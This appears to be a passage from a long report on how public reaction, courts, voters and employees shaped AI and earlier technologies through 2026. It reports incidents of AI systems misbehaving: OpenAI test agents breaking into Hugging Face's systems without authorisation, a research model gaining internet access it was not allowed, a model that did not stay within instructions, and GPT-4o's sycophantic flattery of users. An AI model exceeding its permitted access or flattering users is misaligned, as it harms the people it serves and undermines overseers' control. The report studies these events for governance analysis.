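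For example, if 60 of the first 100 speakers are positive and 30 of the next 100 are, approval drops from 60% to 45% even though nobody has changed their mind. Twitter users aren't representative of the public, and the researchers had to infer people's jobs. Still, the result suggests that enthusiasm can fall without people becoming disappointed with the product. Louise Brown's birth seems to have reassured people who already had doubts about IVF, whereas ChatGPT brought people into the discussion who had not been paying attention.

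The product also brought in money. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, published by Sherwood News in 2026. An intermediate product can speed up work towards the endpoint because customers and investors pay for more chips and researchers.

It also gave authors and newspapers a reason to sue companies for training their models on copyrighted work. In 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, over copies from pirate libraries. But the judge had already ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use.

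Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI that a U.S. Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. She argues that they supplied the stories through which senators understood AI, and that these stories made stricter kinds of regulation look unworkable or even un-American. Transcripts can't show whether the testimony changed anyone's vote, but Congress passed no general AI law in those two years.

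### Users and the over-flattering model

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised nearly everything they said, including bad ideas and risky decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained the error in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Developers train a chatbot partly by rewarding the answers they want. For this update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the other rewards that had kept flattery in check. Some testers had felt something was off, but users in trials seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI released it. Users had encouraged the flattery by rating individual answers, but they complained once they saw its cumulative effect, and their complaints led OpenAI to remove it.

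In the second protest, by contrast, users wanted a model back. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people had grown attached to the old model's warmth, and some said losing it was like losing a friend. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. It then retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

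The protest kept the model available for about six more months, too short a time to count as a redirection. But it showed OpenAI that customers value a model's manner as well as its ability, a point the literature on superintelligence had not discussed. Giving in also cost OpenAI little, since the model already existed and the people who wanted it were paying.

### Companion chatbots, courts and legislators

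Some companies sell chatbots as friends, partners or fictional characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued one of them, Character.AI, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become closely attached to one of its characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. She declined to rule, at that stage, that the chatbot's words were protected speech. Such a ruling would have made similar cases much harder to bring. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle.

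California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025 that took effect the following January. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that the chatbot is a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue. The governor vetoed a stricter bill because he feared it would keep minors from using such products at all. In August 2025, Illinois had already forbidden companies to offer AI as therapy, though licensed therapists may still use it for office work.

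Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, regard much of the alarm about AI as a moral panic. They cite research suggesting that people often exaggerate how much companion chatbots isolate their users. That may be true of the average user, but a court has to decide the case of one child, and an average can hide a small number of severe cases. The laws also avoid the vagueness that Luccioni and LaCroix criticise, because they cover a particular kind of product and group of users. A company can still improve the underlying model and sell it to adults.

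### Employees

AI companies depend on a fairly small number of skilled people, which gives those people influence that customers lack. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to design AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

Google's promise lasted almost seven years, longer than most of the changes in AI so far, but it covered only one company and depended on the managers who had made it. The Pentagon found other suppliers. In July 2026 employees addressed the speed of development itself in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter's effect is hard to isolate because the year's most serious incident happened in the same month and gave companies their own reason to slow down.

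### Data centres on the ballot

Chatbots used around the world run in data centres, which need large amounts of electricity and often water for cooling. A town that has no say over how OpenAI trains a model can still refuse permission to build a data centre. Luccioni and LaCroix report temporary halts to construction in places including San Francisco, the Canadian city of Hamilton, New York State and Thailand.

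Americans voted on dozens of local measures on data centers in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports 41 measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. Counts of the other results differ. On election night, one tracker listed 33 restrictions as passed or leading, with about a dozen still uncounted. Another, quoted in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), later counted 44 approved.

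The measures also differed greatly in strength. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) claims that voters everywhere except Harwood banned data centres or stopped all planned ones. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts at least six places that did so, despite a headline announcing bans in all ten states. Others chose temporary pauses, limits on energy use, or a public vote before each project. Some measures only advised officials. One of the strictest, in Kansas, imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it.

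Mother Jones adds that 77% of voters on these measures rejected data centres, although the industry and its allies had outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. The spending figure comes from a group that opposes data centres. The 77% is also weak evidence of national opinion, because citizens had put more than half of the measures on the ballot, presumably in places where they expected to win.

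Democrats also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all important states for data centres, after campaigning for tough restrictions, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). The new Texas governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the state legislature could pass restrictions. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a sales-tax exemption projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. An organiser in El Paso told her that rural voters resented hearing there was no money for schools while data centres received billions.

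Texas matters most to the industry, because it accounts for about a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due to open by 2030. But analysts quoted by the Free Press Journal expected tighter rules more than broad bans, and thought companies might build in other states instead. Congress is also moving towards tighter rules. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change the federal permitting process and protect other electricity customers from the costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If the bill passes, companies may pay more for power but still build as much as they would have otherwise.

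### From the July incident to the December deadlines

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, without OpenAI's authorisation. OpenAI began a broad review of its models' actions and has since told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

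Two companies then slowed parts of their own work. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

In September one of OpenAI's research models gained internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, rebuilt its security and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. In late September it also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its instructions in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story from that month.

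On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies voluntarily promised internal controls and outside audits of their most advanced models. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies over regulating them. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary promises can still come to define reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If somebody sues over a harmful model, a court may ask why its maker did less than the signatories had promised.

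Trump signed an executive order the same day that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now, both terms have the same legal meaning, so the government's new term covers chatbots and spam filters as well as the endpoint that Good and Bostrom had in mind. Kelly's point about Alexa applies here in reverse, because a change of vocabulary can also make a forecast appear to have come true.

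The follow-up was mostly administrative. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 22 October the safety groups METR and Redwood Research disclosed further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

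Administration officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. Each company is to hire an outside auditor and form an internal monitoring team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A committee of independent directors should also meet by then to review compliance.

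Binding rules came mainly from the states. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026 over the industry's objections. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 act with a weaker one that relies on notices to consumers, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original.

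The federal government has tried to override such laws for more than a year. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, but a president cannot repeal them. States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to an industry association.

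The midterms changed this dispute by giving Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from imposing their own safety disclosure, audit and incident-reporting requirements on developers of the largest models. On 19 November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states require more than the federal law, but not less. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, and Trump can veto any bill the new Congress passes.

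### What people say in surveys

Surveys show that Americans are worried about AI, but the answers depend on the question.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 5,023 US adults | Whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited, 38% equally both |
| Pew Research Center, August 2024 | 5,410 US adults | What effect AI will have on the United States over the next 20 years | 17% positive, compared with 56% of AI experts in a separate survey |
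| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Whether to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 80% would keep the rules, 9% would rather develop AI as quickly as possible |

When Pew first asked about AI in daily life, in 2021, only 37% of respondents were more concerned than excited. The big increase came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT had just made AI familiar, and the figure has hardly changed since. Gallup asked people to choose between safety and speed without mentioning any personal downside, such as a worse product or a lost job, so its results probably overstate how much people would give up for stricter rules.

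In an August 2026 survey by the climate news outlet Heatmap, 75% of respondents opposed a data centre in their community. In Ohio, 55% did. FOX 2 Detroit reports that another Pew survey found six in ten adults would be uncomfortable with a new one in their area. These figures don't measure opposition to AI itself, because somebody can oppose a data centre for its noise or its effect on electricity bills and still use a chatbot every day.

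The most quoted poll result from the midterms has a similar weakness. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The poll combined the two subjects in one question and did not record which way they influenced people's votes. In a Marquette University poll of Wisconsin voters before the election, data centres were unpopular but ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy as a concern.

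Luccioni and LaCroix think vague public opposition helps AI companies, because protesters who attack "AI" as a single unstoppable force repeat the industry's own account of how powerful its products are. Posters at the protests range from killer robots to figures on water use. The argument fits those posters better than it fits the ballot measures, which regulate data centers' water and electricity use without addressing what AI can do.

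### Whether any of this has slowed AI

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025, with GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra. That is about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's estimated trend of 14 to 15. The index shows no sign that users, courts, towns or employees had slowed the improvement of the best models by then.

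But the index could hardly have shown the effect of the pauses. At 15 points a year, a complete two-week stop would hold the index back by about 0.6 points, and Epoch's own tables have differed by 0.4 points for a single model. And when one company pauses, its competitors keep working. GPT-6 Astra came out before the September pause and the elections, and a data centre that a town rejected in November would not have opened for at least a year. A ranking of released models also omits any model that a company has built but not released. Some feedback has instead sped up progress, since revenue from chatbots paid for part of the gains that the index records.

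By December 2026, feedback had clearly changed which models companies release, who may use them and where data centres can go, but it had not visibly changed how capable the best models are. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, found a similar range of pressures on individual AI systems. They sorted the reasons organisations abandon them into six groups, including ethical concerns, objections from staff or users, legal risk and lack of resources. In real cases, the reasons often had little to do with ethics. An organisation can abandon a system for any of these reasons while the underlying models keep improving.

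Those who believe in Vinge's third mechanism expect this to continue. If every company fears that a competitor will get there first, none can risk a long delay, and governments that fear a foreign rival will not impose one. The short pauses and the accord without penalties fit this view. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits it less well, because OpenAI gave up a planned product though no law required it to. But OpenAI shelved the model because it did not reliably follow instructions, a fault that customers would not have wanted either. The decision therefore shows that a company will hold back a faulty product, but not what it would do with a reliable but unpopular one.

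Fisher and Severini add that the belief partly creates the competition it describes. People who are convinced that superintelligence is coming and that the winner will take most of the gains have a strong reason to race, whether or not they are right. The White House accord weakens that reason slightly because the same deadlines apply to all six signatories, but Chinese developers have made no such promise.

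## What the cases share and where they differ

In none of the six cases did people get what the early enthusiasts had pictured, but the causes and the results differed.

| Technology | Imagined endpoint | First product in wide use | Channel that acted first | What changed | Reversed later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Electricity that gets cheaper with every plant | Large light-water reactors | Public reaction | Timing, place | In part: American construction has restarted, but Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 |
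| Supersonic flight | Supersonic jets on most long routes | None (airlines flew only 14 Concordes) | Public reaction | Timing, permitted uses | Not yet: the FAA proposed replacing its ban in June 2026 |
| Nanotechnology | Assemblers that build things molecule by molecule | Fine powders, coatings and chip parts | Intermediate products | Form | No |
| Human embryos | Children made to specification outside the body | IVF for infertile couples | Public reaction, mainly from funders and scientists | Form, permitted uses, place | In part: embryo testing has spread to height and IQ, but bans on gene-edited children have held |
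| Self-driving cars | A private car that drives itself anywhere | Driver assistance | Intermediate products | Timing, form, place | In part: robotaxi areas have grown, but private cars still need a driver |
| AI | A machine better than people at all intellectual work | Chatbots | Intermediate products | Permitted uses, place, release dates | Too early to say: the training pauses of 2026 ended within weeks |

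The fourth column relies partly on judgement, because several channels often acted within a few years of each other. It also leaves out technical difficulty, which held back assemblers and driverless cars before any customer or regulator did. People objected to reactors, sonic booms and test-tube babies before the products were common, whereas nanotechnology, driver assistance and chatbots were on sale before most of the objections came. This order matters because a product that already earns money has customers, employees and investors who will defend it.

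Reversals have usually taken decades, as with American reactor construction and the FAA's speed limit.

### Whether competition makes technologies inevitable

These changes would matter little in the long run if every useful technology arrived eventually. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, comes close to claiming this. His technological completion conjecture holds that, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Funding and politics can change the order in which capabilities arrive, but Bostrom expects researchers to reach even the neglected ones, either by an indirect route or because better tools and knowledge make the direct route take only a tiny effort. He compares forecasting to locating a traveller, which may be harder an hour into her journey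 than after five hours, when she has arrived.

Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach however long people tried. Or it might depend on one particular technology that people could develop but never do. The condition could also fail. Fisher and Severini note that sceptics such as Modis say wars and economic crises could break a long trend.

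The conjecture does not explain why people would adopt a technology that many of them dislike. Allan Dafoe, who works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind and wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism, attributes this to competition in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He answers the common objection to determinism, that a technology only opens a door, by saying that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Many groups can ignore a new technology, but if one group gains an advantage from it, the others have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

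Dafoe thinks that scholars who study how particular designs came about, as Pinch and Bijker did with the bicycle, have the wrong tools for explaining long trends. Tracing who decided what cannot explain why the number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady rate for decades, or why Germany and Japan returned to their pre-war economic growth paths so soon after 1945. He also suspects that many claims of path dependence are overstated. Both approaches can be right at different scales, since competition may ensure that some efficient vehicle replaces the horse without determining that vehicle's design.

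Milner and Solstad support part of this account in *Technological Change and the International System*. They argue that leaders who face more competition from other states do more to speed the adoption of new technology because they fear attack or coercion. Most countries adopt technology invented elsewhere, so this is better evidence about how technologies spread than about whether anyone will build them.

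The historian Alex Roland disagrees with Dafoe about military technologies, where Dafoe's case should be strongest. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) reports Roland's argument that their development is not inevitable and that people can resist the pressures behind it. The paper also describes how the success of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, led the American government to spend heavily on science with military uses. That spending created firms and laboratories that stood to gain from more of it. Competition is therefore partly a result of earlier choices, although a country that already faces armed rivals cannot simply choose to be free of them.

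### What the six cases say about the conjecture

The cases barely test Bostrom's conjecture, because it is about which capabilities people obtain, and most of the changes were in how people used them. Engineers could generate nuclear electricity in the 1950s and fly passengers at twice the speed of sound in the 1970s, and a scientist had edited the genes of two children by 2018. Italy's voters, the FAA and about 70 legislatures then restricted what people could do with those capabilities. Bostrom accepts that people may never use a capability they obtain. His conjecture also has no deadline, so forty years without an assembler cannot refute it.

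Dafoe's account more usefully predicts that countries and companies will keep refusing a technology unless doing so puts them far behind their rivals. Most of the cases fit. Closing nuclear plants was expensive for Germany and led to deaths, but gave no other country power over it. A country without supersonic airliners loses almost nothing. Any national advantage from gene-edited children would take at least twenty years to appear, and nobody knows how large it would be. Among robotaxi companies, which compete directly, Cruise's withdrawal left more of the market to Waymo.

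On the evidence so far, social and technical obstacles have delayed American reactors and self-driving cars but ended neither. The limits on heritable gene editing and Italian nuclear power look lasting; Italy has had no working nuclear plant since 1990. The limits on supersonic flight also look lasting, but they may prove to be a long delay if the new FAA rule leads to an airliner. We can't yet draw conclusions from assemblers or superintelligence, because nobody has shown that either can be built. In none of the six cases did every country give up a working technology that offered a large and immediate advantage over rivals.

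Social response affected these outcomes to very different degrees. It matters most for heritable editing, where the law forbids a pregnancy that a laboratory could now attempt, although safety is still a real technical objection. It accounts for only part of the rise in American nuclear construction costs, and it probably mattered less for Concorde than fuel and ticket prices did. Technical difficulty is the main reason that assemblers have not been built and that driverless cars have missed their deadlines.

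### The Picturephone, which failed without opponents

AT&T's Picturephone, a telephone with a screen and camera, shows that a forecast can be badly wrong even when hardly anyone objects to the product. AT&T showed it at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and opened public booths where a three-minute call cost $16 to $27. A new version for homes and offices began service at eight companies in Pittsburgh on 1 July 1970, according to TechSpot's *The world's first commercial video conferencing call took place 50 years ago* (2020). Customers paid $150 for installation and $160 a month, or more than $1,000 in 2020 money. The monthly fee included only 30 minutes of calls, so a customer who used them all paid $5.33 a minute.

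Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* reports that AT&T officials predicted 100,000 Picturephone subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 Picturephones. By July 1974 it had five, according to AT&T's history, which BizTech (2017) quotes. National figures conflict. Engadget puts the number in use by 1973 at about 450, while Reason cites only 100 subscribers that year and nine in 1977. AT&T's history refers to hundreds, mostly in Chicago, which fits the higher figure better. Even 450 is less than half a percent of what the company expected for 1975.

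Price was an obvious problem for the Picturephone, which needed three pairs of wires instead of one, with an amplifier every mile. *Our love affair with the videophone* reports that AT&T spent about $500 million on research and development between 1966 and 1973, and that two business researchers, Schnaars and Wymbs, later listed cost and a depressed economy among five reasons for the failure. But a lower price might not have been enough. A. Michael Noll, who had done market research as a manager at AT&T, concluded in a 1992 study that neither cost nor technology had much to do with the failure, according to NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone*. Seeing the other person added little to a telephone call, and some people preferred not to be seen.

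The small number of users made both problems worse. A Pittsburgh customer in 1971 could call at most 32 other sets, and AT&T offered no long-distance service. On a network with 100,000 subscribers, each could have called 99,999 others for the same fee. The positive feedback that locked in the QWERTY keyboard worked against the Picturephone, since every customer who left made the service less useful to the rest.

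AT&T tried again in 1992 with a colour videophone that used an ordinary telephone line. According to Digital Trends, it cost $1,499 and gave a poor picture, and AT&T dropped it by 1995. Video calling became common only when computers and mobile phones included it. People had bought those devices for other reasons, so a video call cost them almost nothing extra, and they could call anyone else who had one.

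This is close to Bostrom's picture of a neglected capability that later becomes easy. But engineers had the capability in 1970, and the public did not use it widely until more than thirty years later, on a different kind of machine. No regulator or protest movement caused that delay. So if a technology fails to arrive on time, we need direct evidence of resistance before we blame the public. A forecast can also fail because people do not want the product enough.

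### Maas's list and the electric car

Two research projects have looked for technologies that people held back or gave up. One is *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas. It surveys publicly documented candidate cases from many centuries in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a promising technology, often one that others at the time considered inevitable.

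Some of the delays he lists had trivial causes. For centuries nobody in England built mechanised sawmills, because people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Others came from policy, such as Japan's restrictions on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, which lasted about 250 years. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military research agency, also ended a ten-year AI programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

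Maas argues that such a list undercounts restraint, because people remember failures of arms control more readily than machines that were never built. He adds that people looking back tend to assume an abandoned technology could never have worked. That is a fair warning, but it is just as easy to assume wrongly that the technology would have worked. Maas writes that electric cars were as common as petrol cars in America in the 1900s and then declined because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring.

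Batteries offer a simpler explanation, and the case looks more like a limit of the technology than like restraint. The average energy density of batteries rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone, and electric cars became serious competitors only towards the end of that period. Early batteries also did not take drivers far, which gave those who wanted to tour a practical reason to prefer petrol. Batteries might have improved sooner if more people had bought electric cars, but this would have to account for a very large gap, and there is no comparable evidence that ideas about masculinity greatly reduced those sales.

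Maas accepts that motives are hard to establish, and says that in some of his cases people gave up because they thought the technology was too costly or unworkable. He finds real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion in only a few cases. Those are the important ones for AI because they show that governments sometimes stop developing a technology for reasons other than technical failure.

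### What AI Impacts learned from three resisted technologies

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a narrower rule. It looks for cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others or some other concern that would not affect them directly. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then pick promising ones to study. Their three main studies cover nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials.

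Geoengineering means deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion a year, but climate scientists and campaigners have prevented most of the research. In a human challenge trial, doctors infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first one for Covid-19 took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in other ways.

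These cases mainly show that social norms can stop a technology, especially when enforceable rules support them. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators would have risked its standing in medicine as well as a fine. Scientists have particular influence over such norms while a field is small. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering, the number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold within two years. Richard Smalley's campaign against assemblers also suggests that one prestigious scientist can have a large effect.

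A second lesson is that regulators take the blame when something they approved goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well. Suppose a product has a 95% chance of bringing benefits worth 100 and a 5% chance of causing harm worth 500. For society, the expected value of approval is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 500, or 70. For an official held responsible only for the harm, it is −25, so refusing is safer. This imbalance can change. In 2025 and 2026 American politicians pressed nuclear regulators to approve reactors faster, which gave the regulators a reason to fear delay as well.

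Restrictions also prevent learning. Opponents of geoengineering experiments object that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but showing this requires experiments. American nuclear builders lost their experience in a similar way. AI Impacts is unsure how far this applies to AI, because a company can keep improving a dangerous system in private without selling it.

The group's biggest doubt about its own cases is whether anyone had a strong incentive to pursue the technologies. Nuclear power makes the air cleaner for everyone, but utilities cannot charge for that benefit. Faster vaccines would have saved many lives without necessarily earning Pfizer or Moderna more money. If companies could not easily profit from these gains, the cases are weak evidence of how companies behave when they expect to profit. AI companies already earn billions from their products, which suggests that restraint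 will be harder for AI.

### Technologies that spread despite the alarm

Maas and AI Impacts both searched for technologies that people had resisted, so their collections, like the six cases, have what researchers call selection on the outcome. Suppose a hundred technologies caused serious alarm, and alarm stopped ten of them. Someone who read only about those ten might conclude that alarm usually stops a technology, when it did so one time in ten. To estimate the real rate, somebody would have to list alarming technologies without knowing what happened to each one.

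*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how the printing press, the elevator, novels, film, radio, comic books and video games all spread despite causing public fear and often new laws. IVF belongs on this list too. Dickinson's examples are skewed in the opposite direction from the cases in this report. He mostly chose technologies that look harmless today, which makes the fears look foolish.

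None of these works counts both kinds of case by the same rule, so none gives a percentage that a forecaster could apply to AI.

### Which conditions carry over to AI

Most comparisons between AI and nuclear technology concern weapons and arms control rather than power stations. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear field. The same differences recur in these works: AI is software, private companies lead its development, it changes faster than institutions can, and there is no agreement about its dangers comparable to the reaction after Hiroshima. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because it teaches what to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI treaty that froze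 one country's lead would probably be rejected for the same reason.

Large facilities are the closest parallel. Inspectors can recognise a reactor long before it is finished, and training the most advanced AI models also takes huge data centres that neighbours can see and vote against. But AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI may look just like one updating a search engine. The parallel is even weaker after training. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run.

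AI has few developers for now, and even fewer factories make the best chips. One of the works Hatz reviews argues that governments could verify an AI treaty about as well as they have verified nuclear ones if they concentrated on chips. But Maas found that past restraint was easier when a single institution controlled a technology and when the technology had no profitable uses during its development. AI has several rival developers and a very profitable intermediate product. Maas also thought that public aversion was weaker for AI, but he wrote before ChatGPT and the data-centre votes of 2026.

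Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict international limits on AI. He argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide they want to. The agreement he imagines would ban training runs above a certain size and keep large groups of chips in monitored data centres. Better algorithms would undermine it, because they let developers build equally capable AI with less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

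Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train, and inspectors cannot find groups of 100 or fewer. Developers could escape inspection once training had become a thousand times more efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, that takes

years = ln(1000) ÷ ln(g)

which is 6.3 years if g is 3, but only 1.7 years if g is 60. Faster chips would shorten both periods. American nuclear regulators had much longer to revise their rules, and their delays gave nobody a way to build a reactor in a garage.

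Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and likewise the training or release of a dangerous model. The files for the largest openly available models are about a terabyte, and no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. He considers society's dependence on AI difficult to reverse, but not impossible. Almost nobody depended on Concorde, so grounding it was easy. Firms that have reorganised their work around AI would lose much more if they had to give it up, and OpenAI's customers protested within days when the company withdrew a single model. To limit that loss, Barnett would let people keep using existing models that are safe.

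A more basic difference is that one AI system might cause enormous harm by itself. AI Impacts notes that someone worried about nuclear waste can regard two power stations as about twice as bad as one. When harm grows with the number of stations, partial restraint helps, so Italy could reduce its own risk while France kept building. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, a ban that held in most countries might achieve very little. Nobody knows whether a single system will be able to do this, and experts disagree strongly.

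Barnett admits there are no clear points of no return, and concludes that governments should act early. This argument could justify almost any restriction, because no evidence could show that the restriction came too soon. The argument is more convincing for the more modest measures he proposes, such as recording where chips are and requiring companies to report what their models can do. These would keep Collingridge's options open without requiring governments to decide now whether to use them.

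### Whether public backlash produces bad law

Dickinson fears the opposite mistake. He thinks people first marvel at a new technology, then fear it, and then pass laws that outlast the fear. Legislators cannot know enough about a fast-moving field to write detailed rules for it, so large companies, which do know enough, shape the rules to suit themselves and keep smaller competitors out. Agencies then take years to update the rules. Dickinson would leave most problems to general laws on negligence, contracts and fraud, which judges can apply to new technologies case by case.

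The FAA's 1973 rule is good evidence for his view, because it removed much of the reason to design quieter aircraft and is still in force. The British embryo law counts against it, because Parliament took years to write the law and clinics still grew under it. California's rules for driverless cars improved with experience, once the state could restrict part of a company's service instead of all of it. Specific laws seem to work better when legislators take their time and officials can adjust the penalty.

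A weakness of general law is that courts usually act only after an accident, such as the one in Tempe. The prospect of paying compensation can still make companies more careful, provided that both the company and someone who can sue it would survive. Dickinson and Barnett both worry about early decisions that nobody can undo. Dickinson is concerned with laws, which a legislature can at least repeal, while Barnett's main example is a dangerous model that people have already copied.

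## Forecasts that change what they predict

Barnett publishes his forecasts so that governments will act on them, and if governments act in time, the forecasts may never come true. By contrast, predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit, as the American sociologist Robert Merton noted in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948).

Merton illustrated the difference with an imaginary bank, set in 1932. The bank is sound until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails because it cannot repay everyone at once. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. The mistake is hard to expose afterwards, because anyone who spread the rumour can point to the failed bank as proof. In a footnote he mentioned the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy", which becomes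 false because people who hear it act to prevent the outcome. This is now usually called a self-defeating forecast.

The effect of a forecast depends largely on whether people want to do what others are doing. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, distinguishes "trackers", who copy what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, so a forecast of a run helps to start one. Drivers who hear that a road will be jammed are hermits, and if enough of them take another road, the jam doesn't form.

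### Sleepwalk bias and the replies to it

The philosopher Stefan Schubert thinks forecasters regularly overlook self-defeating forecasts. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Schubert (2016) used the term sleepwalk bias for the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster they can foresee. His examples include Karl Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution, forecasts of environmental disaster, forecasts that the world would run out of resources, and the fear that computers would fail in 2000 because many stored only the last two digits of the year.

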